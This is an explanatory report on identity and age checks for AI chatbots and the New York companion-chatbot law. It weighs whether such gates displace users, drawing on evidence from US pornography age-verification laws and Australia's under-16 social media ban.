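# Do identity checks on AI push users to riskier alternatives?

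## What is an identity gate on AI, and who faces one today?

An identity gate is a rule that gives access to a service, or to one of its features, only after the user proves something about who they are, such as their age, legal name, employer or country. Banks and casinos have long worked under such rules. Companies that run large AI models began to adopt them in 2025, and lawmakers have begun to impose them. The proof is usually a photographed identity document, a selfie, or a software estimate of age based on a face or a pattern of use. Supporters expect gates to keep children out of harmful conversations and criminals away from powerful tools, while sceptics expect much of the same activity to move to services with weaker safeguards or none.

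If a chatbot service starts requiring a passport and a live selfie, a woman who pays for it and uses it for work has four options. She can submit them and carry on (compliance), keep using the same service without passing the check (circumvention), move to a service that has no gate (substitution), or give up that use altogether. Cessation is the share of earlier use that stops after a gate appears.

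People mix these responses. Someone may hand over a passport at one company and take their more private questions to another. A person who complies may still have their document rejected, which leaves only the other three responses. If a gate covers only one feature, a person who fails the check can go without that feature and keep using the rest of the service.

### What gates check, and what they are for

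Some gates check age. Any way of doing this is called age assurance, whether by checking a document, estimating age from a face, or inferring it from behaviour. Only a document check has to reveal a name, so an age gate can work without identifying the user. Other gates check legal identity, as banks do in know-your-customer (KYC) checks before or while serving a client. Gates on organisations check whether a company exists and whether the user may act for it. Gates on country or nationality check where the user is, which passport they hold, or who owns their employer. These can point to different countries, as when a Chinese citizen lives in Paris and works for a Swedish company.

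In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had no immediate way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The drawbacks of identity gates should be weighed against this episode, because a company that cannot check some users may have to shut out all of them.

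A passport shows more than a name, so a person who uses one to prove their name may fail the check for another reason. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* listed reasons an account might be closed after a check, including that the user was under 18 or had created the account in a country the company does not serve.

Identity gates on AI have three aims. The first is to protect minors, for example from sexual or manipulative exchanges with a chatbot. The second is to prevent misuse by adults, such as fraud, propaganda or computer intrusion. The third is to keep a model from rival states and from firms that would copy it, mostly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies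 operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gave distillation as a reason for the ban.

Whether a user's response to a gate counts as a failure depends on the gate's aim. A fourteen-year-old who leaves a gated chatbot for one without safeguards has defeated the purpose of an age gate. When a rival laboratory has to use a weaker model, the gate has withheld what it was meant to withhold, so for the third aim substitution is close to success. Fraudsters fall somewhere between, depending on how well the alternative works for fraud.

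### OpenAI's check on organisations

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced an identity check called Verified Organization for customers of its API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. One API customer may build a product for thousands of people whom OpenAI never sees. To get access to the most advanced models, someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. It had recently announced that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea that it suspected of surveillance and influence operations.

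Outsiders suspected that OpenAI also wanted to protect its intellectual property. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was investigating whether a group linked to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had drawn large amounts of data through the API in late 2024 to train models. The research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, listed preventing intellectual property theft among the likely reasons for the check, along with enforcing usage limits and connecting dangerous requests to real people. The last reason works differently from the others, because a gate that attaches a name to every request may deter misuse by people who pass it, even if it turns nobody away.

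OpenAI has since widened the check. By October 2026 it could require business verification, identity verification or both before opening certain products, features, models or programmes, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business may have to supply its official name and address, a tax or registration number and its intended use of the models, and OpenAI may run a risk screening on the answers. The 90-day rule has gone, and an individual can now verify only one account or organisation. The consequences of failing are fairly mild, because applicants keep whatever access they already had. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company may also ask ordinary users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity models only through vetted access, which means that it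 must first approve the user or organisation. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that from 1 September 2026 those users also need a physical security key.

### Selective checks on Claude

Anthropic began checking the identities of some Claude users in April 2026. Most users will not have seen the prompt, and the company has described those who do in several ways. Its current help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists three occasions for a check: when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. In June, a spokesperson gave a narrower description, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). The spokesperson said the check was for a small subset of accounts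 that Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but had not banned, and that it gave their owners a way to appeal. By November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported two more specific triggers: access from a region Anthropic does not serve, and unauthorised resale of Claude access.

These descriptions cover both customers who want a sensitive function and users already under suspicion. Without the check, Anthropic would close the accounts of users under suspicion, so the check may let some of them keep access.

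To verify their identity with Anthropic, users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital IDs. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. An outside vendor, Persona, collects and holds the images. According to Techzine, the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July and provided the legal basis for the ID checks did not cover business customers on Team, Enterprise or API plans, but Anthropic's help page now also covers business verification.

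The number of people affected is unknown. ID Tech Wire pointed out the lack of figures early, in *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, and EconoTimes noted that Anthropic had still released no total for checks or account closures by 12 November. Claude has tens of millions of monthly users, so even one in a thousand would be tens of thousands of people.

It is also unclear whether nationality matters in practice. Anthropic's rules depend on where a user is and who owns the user's company. Yet holders of Russian passports have reported being suspended right after the check, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was the cause. Some users who showed Chinese passports lost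 access and others kept it, which suggests there is no blanket rule on Chinese passports, but individual users' posts are weak evidence for any rule.

### New York's chatbot law

Both companies chose to introduce their gates, but New York has passed a law requiring one that covers far more people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

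The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". These include a chatbot presenting itself as human or as having feelings, claiming a relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, or raising the user's emotions unprompted. The list also covers the use of personal or health details from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before, sexual content, and encouragement of self-harm, drug abuse, or keeping secrets from adults. The attorney general may add to it. An operator may offer these features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine that.

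The definition of "companion" covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which fits a general assistant such as ChatGPT as well as an app that plays a girlfriend. Systems for a company's internal use are exempt. Systems for customer service and for research or technical assistance are also exempt, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

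Adults will face the gate too. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18, and under that definition alone, an operator could remain unaware of users' ages by never asking. The second condition prevents this, and the law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that it shifts the burden towards affirmative age assurance. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft on the same ground, saying that the bill would gate every user.

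Until the attorney general's regulations are in place, the statute sets its own standard for the check. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention. An operator may accept a user's own statement of age only when the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court may also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms the operator trained on it.

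An operator can also avoid the check by removing the twelve features for everyone in the state, as *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. New Yorkers might then see no gate, but they might leave because the chatbot is less warm and remembers less. It is uncertain how much an operator would have to remove. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined.

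The law covers users who are physically in New York, even if they hide their location from an operator with a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN routes a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the person appears to be there. Some operators may ignore the law, and a covered service that does not apply the check is noncompliant. The law is harder to apply to private use of an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's files and run it, so its maker cannot check or ban users. Popular AI notes that the statute does not expressly forbid such use, though someone who offers the model to the public may become an operator.

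Age checks have some constitutional backing in the United States. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify that visitors are adults, reasoning that it burdens adults' protected speech only incidentally. The decision concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for chatbots that flatter users.

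### Two hypotheses

Much harmful use of AI is casual, and an identity gate may deter people who can't be bothered to find a passport. A gate can also help enforce bans, since someone with one passport cannot easily return under ten names. Age assurance allows a company to protect children without treating every adult as a child. Koh (2026) argues in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that protections for teenagers miss many of them while accounts are optional and nobody checks the age a user enters. For instance, people can use Google's Gemini without an account, while Anthropic requires one and analyses activity to find and disable the accounts of minors.

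The opposing hypothesis is displacement, in which gates move harm elsewhere instead of preventing it. The people with the strongest reasons to avoid a check are often the ones it is meant to stop, and they will make the effort to leave. They leave the services most likely to have safeguards, because the companies that put up gates are the careful ones and those that regulators can reach. Once they leave, the provider can no longer refuse their requests or respond if they are in distress.

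Koh accepts part of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Because users will migrate to the least restricted chatbots, Koh argues, every chatbot should have to check. This remedy works for services that comply with the mandate, but not for open-weight models or services that don't comply.

The disagreement is over two quantities. The first is how many of the people who leave stop and how many move to an alternative. The second is the risk ratio, meaning harm per unit of use on the alternative divided by harm per unit on the gated service before the gate. In an invented example, a gate drives away 100 hours of use, of which 60 stop and 40 move to an ungated service. Total harm falls if the ungated service is less than two and a half times as harmful per hour, and rises if it is more. This calculation assumes that the people who move are no more dangerous than those who stop. That is doubtful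 for deliberate misuse, and if it is wrong, the calculation overstates the gate's benefit.

### Why pornography laws are the nearest precedent

AI companies have published little data for estimating those quantities. There is much better data on laws that require age checks for pornography. US states introduced these laws at different dates from 2023 onwards. Large sites complied or withdrew while others ignored the law, and search engines recorded what people looked for next.

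Traffic also changes with the season and with fashion, so researchers compare places with the law to places without it instead of only comparing before and after. In a difference-in-differences study, they subtract the change in places without the law from the change in places with it. If visits fall from 100 to 60 in a state with the law, and from 100 to 90 in states without it, the estimated effect is (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30. The estimate is sound only if visits in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law.

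Synthetic control compares the affected state with a weighted average of states without the law. The researcher chooses the weights, which are never negative and add up to one, so that the average closely tracks the affected state before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the law. To judge whether that gap could be chance, the researcher repeats the exercise on states that passed no law and checks how large a gap appears for them.

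VPNs can bias both methods. A Texan whose traffic seems to come from Colorado disappears from the Texan count and may be counted in the comparison group. People who get around the law then look like people who stopped, so the law's effect looks larger than it is.

The analogy with AI is closest for age gates on chatbots, where the users in question are also teenagers and the check is much the same. It is weaker for other AI checks. Pornography sites are near-perfect substitutes for one another, but AI models differ in ability, so a programmer who leaves a leading model may lose a lot. Pornography sites check visitors on arrival, often before they have an account. Claude's checks have reached people who had paid for a year or longer and had work in progress, which gives them more reason to comply. The pornography studies measure searches and visits rather than harm, so they can help estimate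 how many users stop and how many move elsewhere, but not the risk ratio. They also describe large populations, whereas a gate against misuse is meant to stop a small number of determined people, and a law that ended 90% of visits could still fail to stop any of them.

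## Where did users go when US states required age checks for pornography?

On 1 January 2023, Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. Its law covers any site where more than a third of the material is pornographic, and a site can comply by checking government IDs or using a commercial age-check service. By the end of 2025, 24 more states had similar laws in force, and most followed Louisiana's wording closely. Sites that ignore these laws risk fines, which can reach $5,000 a day in Louisiana.

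Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, including adults, in 23 of the 25 states. It stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law does not apply to it. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, changed nothing. Their owner is Czech, and states have trouble enforcing fines against foreign companies. Pornhub's owner is also foreign, but the economists Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suspect in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* that Pornhub blocked visitors because it is better known and had already been through a scandal over videos of child abuse.

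Smaller sites mostly ignored the laws. According to Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, researchers loaded the million most visited websites from Texas, Georgia and New York in August 2025 and looked for the software of 30 age-check vendors. Among sites that label themselves as adult, they found it on only 13.7% in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas. Both figures are lower bounds, because the crawler would miss a check that appears only at login. Texans could easily find sites that did not ask for ID. In mid-2024 the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, ran three common searches through a Texas server. In each search, only one of the top 20 links asked for proof of age, according to the *Appendix* to the group's published figures. Some of the other links led to social media or to sites that had blocked the state.

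These laws created a natural experiment, in which similar people were treated differently without anyone designing a study. The dominant service closed to people on one side of a state line, while its nearest rivals stayed open to people on both sides.

### Counting the hours

Brown and colleagues tracked how people spent their time online using data from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences by rewarding people for installing software that logs the sites they visit. The panel included 554,866 computers, phones and tablets between January 2022 and December 2024. Comscore locates a device by its owner's registered details, so it still counts someone in Texas as a Texas user when they connect through a VPN.

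Pornhub blocked states at different dates, which causes trouble for a simple difference-in-differences study. A state that lost access in 2023 could end up as the comparison for one that lost it in 2024, although its own users had already changed their habits. Brown and colleagues avoided this by setting up a separate comparison for each of 15 states. Each one runs from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, and compares devices in that state only with devices in states that had no block during those weeks. The researchers then stacked the 15 comparisons and estimated one set of effects from this equation:

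minutes = device effect + week effect + β(τ) × (1 if the device is in the blocked state, τ weeks from the block) + error

The device effect accounts for how much time each device usually spends on a site, and the week effect accounts for changes that affected everyone that week. β(τ) is the extra change in the blocked state beyond these. It was close to zero before the block, as it should be.

Between four and eight weeks after the block, time on Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes per device per week from 1.40, or 54%. Time on XVideos rose by about a third and time on XNXX by about a fifth. Time on all adult sites together fell by 0.50 minutes from 6.34, or 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 11%). The averages are small because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

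Brown and colleagues then divided the time people spent on the 25 most used adult sites, which account for about three-quarters of the total. They marked a site as compliant if it checked ages or blocked the states with laws. They counted time that remained on compliant sites as circumvention, extra time on noncompliant sites as substitution, and the overall drop as cessation.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time on the top 25 sites | Share of time on compliant sites |
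|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Stayed on compliant sites (circumvention) | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved to noncompliant sites (substitution) | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped (cessation) | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Of every 100 hours, about 50 were on sites where nothing changed, 30 continued on the gated sites, 10 moved and 10 stopped. Total viewing therefore fell by about 10%, which is the relevant figure for a legislator who wants to reduce it. Of the hours affected by a gate, 59% continued, 21% moved and 21% stopped. These percentages are the closer guide for a single AI company's gate, because the 50 hours on ungated sites resemble time that people already spend with rival chatbots, which the company's gate doesn't affect.

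Nearly all the traffic that moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no measurable shift towards the more than 200,000 other adult sites where Comscore recorded visits.

Some of the 10 hours that "stopped" may have moved to platforms that Comscore does not class as adult sites, such as Reddit, which hosts a good deal of pornography. Brown and colleagues estimated that time on Reddit and TikTok rose after the blocks, while time on Twitter did not. Their estimates for the three platforms add up to less than half of the time lost from adult sites, and most of their estimates for non-adult sites are imprecise. The time people stopped spending on pornography is therefore more likely to be a little under 10 hours than over.

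### Weak points in the estimate

Circumvention accounts for the largest share, but it is also the least directly observed, because Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues attribute the remaining time on Pornhub to VPNs because the site was closed and they see little else that could explain it. Some of that time may come from people reading the page that announced the block, and some from devices assigned to the wrong state, since Comscore's market areas cross state lines. When the researchers kept only the areas where more than 80% of people live in one state, time on Pornhub fell by 60% instead of 54%, so location errors may explain a little of what remained.

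The time people spent on the other compliant sites raises a bigger doubt. After the block, people still spent about 0.64 of the original 1.40 minutes on Pornhub (46%). If they spent 1.41 minutes on all compliant sites together, they must have spent about 0.77 of the original 0.99 minutes on the rest (78%), which is a lot for sites behind an age check. Some visitors may have passed the check, which Brown and colleagues count as circumvention because they expect it to be rare. Some sites may not have had a check at the time, since the researchers confirmed each site's status partly by visiting it in May 2026, well over a year after their data end. In either case, VPNs would account for less than 59% of the time on gated sites. The 46% for Pornhub is the safer figure, because only visitors in Louisiana could pass a check there.

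The shares count hours, and the heaviest third of devices with any adult use make up 11.5% of the panel but about 95% of the recorded time. The total would have changed little if everyone who looks at pornography once a month had stopped. *Americans want kids shielded from the internet* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, among Americans who had found a way around an online age check of any kind, 45% had switched to a less regulated site and 22% had used a VPN. In the Comscore panel, circumvention outweighs substitution by about three to one. The survey counts people rather than hours, so the two results could both be right if heavy users set up a VPN while occasional visitors go to whichever site opens.

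The panel is also 87% desktop computers, whereas Pornhub says that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. Phones and tablets, the other 13% of the panel, supply more than half of the recorded minutes, so the imbalance matters less than it seems. Private browsing is harder to account for, because Comscore's software does not record it and people who habitually use private windows may be more reluctant than others to show an ID. A private window does not hide a user's location, so it does not get around a block. Brown and colleagues also found no rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed as private, which suggests that people did not start hiding more of their browsing after the laws.

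Some people in the comparison states may also have faced age checks. The Georgia Tech researchers found age-check software on more than 500 sites when they browsed from New York, which had no such law for pornography. If sites were already adding checks nationwide in 2024, the study understates the effect of age checks.

Everyone in the panel is an adult, so the study measures how the laws affected people they were not aimed at. It also follows them for only eight weeks after each block. Total time on adult sites fell by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, so the effect appeared to be growing, but two months is too short to tell whether the decline lasted or people eventually returned.

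### What the search studies add

Most of the other research relies on Google searches. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity in each state from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's peak week. It compares states that had passed age-check laws with synthetic versions built from states that had not. Its main method estimates the trends that all states share and how strongly each state follows them, so it does not need the fixed, positive weights of ordinary synthetic control.

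Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the synthetic comparison states. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, for "VPN" 23.6% higher and for "porn" 4.3% higher. A court challenge delayed the Texas law, so searches for Pornhub did not fall there when the law was first due to take effect. They fell only when Pornhub left the state months later.

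After a first look at Louisiana, Lang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and method in advance. They then reran the analysis in 3,200 versions, with different start dates, methods and groups of states. Among the versions that tested each outcome, searches for Pornhub fell in 98%, searches for XVideos rose in 98.6% and searches for VPNs rose in 81%. All the exceptions came from versions that dated the change from a law's passage instead of its start. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same percentages.

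Searches for Pornhub fell 51% and searches for XVideos rose 48.1%, but the rise offset only about a third of the fall because people had been searching for Pornhub about three times as often. For every 300 Pornhub searches and 100 XVideos searches before the laws, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. The proportion is higher in the Comscore figures, where compliant sites lost 0.98 minutes and noncompliant ones gained 0.49, so half of the lost time moved. The search study leaves out XNXX, where some of that time went.

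Even with the right base, nobody can tell from searches how many people moved. Google places a search by the user's apparent location, so people who use a VPN look like people who gave up. Regular visitors also type the address or use a bookmark, while people trying an unfamiliar site are more likely to search for it, which could exaggerate the rise for XVideos. Lang and colleagues found that their search data correlated with traffic estimates at 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. Searches and visits therefore tend to rise and fall together, but a 51% fall in searches need not mean a 51% fall in visits.

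*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) followed searches for longer, using weekly Google data for all the states up to September 2025. Ford is an economist at the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank. Searches for "VPN" jumped by 47% in the week that Pornhub blocked a state, then faded over about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and stayed about 25% above their earlier level for as long as Ford tracked them. Ford suggests that VPN searches faded because people had found a workaround and no longer needed to look for one, but they would also have faded if people had lost interest. The lasting rise in searches for "free porn" is better evidence that some people kept looking for other sites.

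Brown and colleagues describe two further studies of the same laws. Spencer (2025) also used Google Trends and found fewer searches for compliant sites and more for noncompliant ones. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used traffic estimates for 24 popular adult sites in five states with a law and ten without. They found that visitors moved from compliant to noncompliant sites and that total visits fell. Traffic is a closer measure of use than searches, but visit counts don't show how long people stayed.

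The Free Speech Coalition, which brought the Supreme Court case over the Texas law, has published larger numbers. Its report *The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws* found that in North Carolina, large compliant sites lost 64% of their visitors between December 2023 and March 2024, while noncompliant sites gained 33%. The group campaigns against these laws, and it compared two months of traffic at a handful of sites it chose, without using another state as a control. Its figures agree with the academic studies on the direction of the shift but are a poor guide to its size.

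### Is a block the same as a check?

Supporters of age checks have two replies to this research. One is that we can learn little about children from searches for VPNs. Ford went beyond the search data and weighed the laws' harms against their benefits. Ford estimated that there are about 25 adult viewers of pornography for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If keeping out one adult does as much harm as keeping out one minor does good, a law must be 25 times as effective at deterring minors as adults to be worthwhile. Ford had no data on how many adults or minors the laws deterred and used surveys of VPN use instead.

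Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* calls this pseudoscience. The article, from a trade publication for the identity-check industry, objects that a search for "VPN" does not show that a minor got past an age check. It adds that the laws are largely meant to stop young children from stumbling on pornography, so whether a determined 17-year-old can get around them is a poor test. It also cites the industry's comparison with speed limits, which most drivers break but few people call useless. The objection to Ford's inference about minors is fair, and Ford acknowledges that Google does not reveal searchers' ages. But it does not affect the Comscore estimates, which don't rely on searches and show adults both continuing to use gated sites and moving to ungated ones.

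The other reply is that Pornhub's block was easy to get around. Pornhub blocked visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), whose members sell age checks, argues in *The VPN Fallacy revisited* that a site relying on IP addresses alone is not really complying, because a VPN so easily defeats it. On this view, Brown and colleagues measured how people respond to a weak block. The point has force, since the 30 hours of circumvention depend on that weakness. No study shows how those hours would have divided between passing a check, moving to another site and stopping if sites had prevented circumvention.

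AVPA also claims in *No, UK porn use was not halved by age verification* that many of its members' clients kept their total number of users after introducing checks in US states, and that only those users' apparent locations changed. It published no data to support this. If the claim is true, very few people stopped using those sites, and circumvention of the checks, which AVPA's members sell, was even more common there than in the Comscore panel.

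Louisiana best shows the effect of a working age check, because Pornhub stayed open there and verified ages. The state's system was also unusually private, telling the site little more than whether a visitor was over 18. Lang and colleagues analysed Louisiana separately and found that searches for Pornhub fell by 35.4 points on Google's scale, compared with an average of 33.8 across all the states with laws. Searches for XVideos rose by 23.7 points, compared with 27.9. The clearest difference was in searches for "VPN", which rose by 5.3 points in Louisiana and 13.3 on average, and the Louisiana rise was not statistically significant in two of the three tests. So a working check reduced searches for Pornhub about as much as a total block did, but it seems to have led fewer people to look for a VPN. Louisiana is only one state, though, and it was the first to act, when the idea was still new.

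The remaining evidence on working checks comes from the companies. Pornhub says its traffic in Louisiana fell by 80% and that elsewhere more than 99% of the users it asked to verify their age did not do so, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *How Often Do Consumers Balk at Doing Online Age Authentication?*. The Free Speech Coalition has collected similar reports from other sites. At JustFor.Fans, three in four visitors left without trying to verify and 9% of those who tried finished, so 2.25% of all visitors completed the check. At xHamster, 6% of visitors tried and half of them succeeded.

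No outsider has audited these numbers, and the companies that supplied them had an interest in showing that the laws drive customers away. Pornhub's 80% figure probably includes people who came back through a VPN and appeared to be in another state. The share of traffic a site keeps can also be higher than the share of visitors who pass the check, since a regular who verifies once may return many times. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a site that offers a check keeps between 1% and 20% of its traffic. Pornhub's block would then be a fair stand-in for a check in this market, because few people would have complied with one.

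Pornography may be a poor guide to how users of other services respond to age checks. Goldman argues that the share of people who leave rather than complete a check depends on how much they need the service, how long they expect to use it, and whether they can find a rival that asks for less. Visitors to a pornography site usually don't need it much, don't expect to use it for long, and can easily find such a rival.

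### Were the new destinations riskier?

Several people who have studied the laws say that users who moved ended up on worse sites. In *Study*, an article for Reason magazine, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) reports that Zeve Sanderson, a co-author of the search study by Lang and colleagues, said the laws drive users towards more dangerous alternatives. Ford warns of violent films and scams on sites that lack the major platforms' moderation. The Free Speech Coalition says the laws benefit illegal and pirate sites.

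None of the studies compared how often visitors to XVideos and Pornhub encountered malware, fraud or videos posted without the consent of the people in them. The available evidence on where users went points away from the worst fears, since those who moved went almost entirely to two of the largest and best-known sites in the industry. Pornhub is also an awkward benchmark for safety, because it deleted all its unverified videos only after a newspaper article about child abuse on the site. That purge also sent viewers to its rivals, according to work by Madio and colleagues (2026) cited by Brown and colleagues.

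There is still a reasonable argument that the sites users moved to were riskier. A site that ignores an age law because its owner is hard to reach may be just as hard to reach over abusive videos, while a site that obeys has shown some concern for what regulators think. If so, the laws added risk only for the 10 hours in every 100 that moved, since the other 50 hours on noncompliant sites were already there.

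Getting around the checks with a VPN carries its own risk, even though the user stays on the same site, because free VPN apps have a poor record. Ford cites research that found many of them leak users' addresses or pass data to trackers. In May 2024, US authorities broke up a network of hijacked computers that criminals had built partly through at least 18 fake free VPN apps. No study has recorded which VPNs people in the affected states chose, so the harm could be trivial or considerable. It falls mainly on adults, who make up most of the sites' audience.

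People may not keep moving to large, familiar sites. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX for failing to comply. If other states follow and win, users who refuse a check will have to choose among smaller, less familiar sites or stop. The Comscore data end in December 2024, when the two biggest sites without age checks were still open to everyone, which may be why there was no visible move to fringe sites.

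## Do age checks keep children out?

The Comscore data on the US pornography laws cover only adults. Most of what researchers know about children comes from Australia, the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms.

The Australian ban took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Threads, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). Each platform chooses its own method of age assurance. The law does not punish children who stay on the platforms, and parents cannot exempt a child from it. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

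### How many children stayed

In the first half of December, platforms cut off about 4.7 million accounts that they had identified as belonging to under-16s, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. These totals count accounts, not children, and one child may have had accounts on several platforms or opened a new account after losing the old one.

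In its March compliance update, eSafety (2026) said that a substantial proportion of under-16s had kept their social media accounts, opened new ones or passed the platforms' age checks. The regulator had surveyed 898 parents in late January, and about seven in ten of the children who had used social media before still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok, according to Shepparton News.

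*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study in the BMJ, surveyed 436 children aged 12 to 16 shortly before the ban and reached 408 of them again about three months later. By then, more than 85% of the under-16s had used at least one covered platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. This higher figure made headlines in June, such as *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (Cornell, 2026). Two-thirds of the under-16s who had used a platform that week had met an age check, but the most common check was a request to state their age.

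Barnes and colleagues also tried to measure how much the ban had reduced use. They compared children just under 16 with children just over it, using a regression discontinuity design. Children born a few weeks apart are alike in most ways, but the ban applies only to those under 16, so a sudden jump in use at that age would be due to the ban. They detected no jump, but the evidence is weak because only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in the comparison of daily use. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points, and a ban could be useful without producing one that large.

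Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, went further in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence*, concluding from this and other Australian studies that "a simple ban is ineffective". The survey does show a possible effect. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds using social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while the share among those aged 16 and over rose from 80% to 89%, widening the gap from 2 points to 20. But the older group had only about 100 members, and the ban doesn't explain why their use rose, so some of the gap may be chance.

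eSafety published the first results of its own evaluation at the end of July. It draws on 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, whom researchers surveyed just before the ban and again in March and April, according to Internet Retailing. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using a platform in any way fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. In other words, the number of account holders fell by a fifth, but the number of users fell by only about one in twenty. Many of the children who lost accounts presumably carried on watching without one. Daily use barely moved, from roughly 60% to 58%, FBC News reports.

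Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, found more children staying away. Of the 228 Australians aged 14 and 15 in their sample, 63.8% had used a covered platform in the past week. Because children might lie about breaking a rule, the researchers also had each child roll a die in private, and the number decided whether the child answered truthfully or gave a fixed answer. Nobody could tell what any one child had done, but the researchers could still work out the overall rate, which was 64.5%, almost the same as the rate from asking directly.

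Two other surveys found shares in the same range. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, found 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds still active on the platforms. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that the market research company Pureprofile found 78%.

| Survey | Children | When | Still using a covered platform |
|---|---|---|---|
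| Barnes and colleagues | 408 aged 12–16, mostly in New South Wales | About March 2026 | More than 85% of under-16s |
| eSafety | 803 aged 10–15 | March–April 2026 | 81.5% (85.9% before the ban) |
| Pureprofile | Under-16s | Published June 2026 | 78% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 228 aged 14–15 | March–April 2026 | 63.8% |
| Molly Rose Foundation | 1,050 aged 12–15 | March 2026 | 61% |

Differences in how the surveys asked about use may explain part of the spread. Bursztyn and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question covering all ten platforms, while Barnes and colleagues asked in more detail, which can remind respondents of uses such as watching a YouTube video without logging in.

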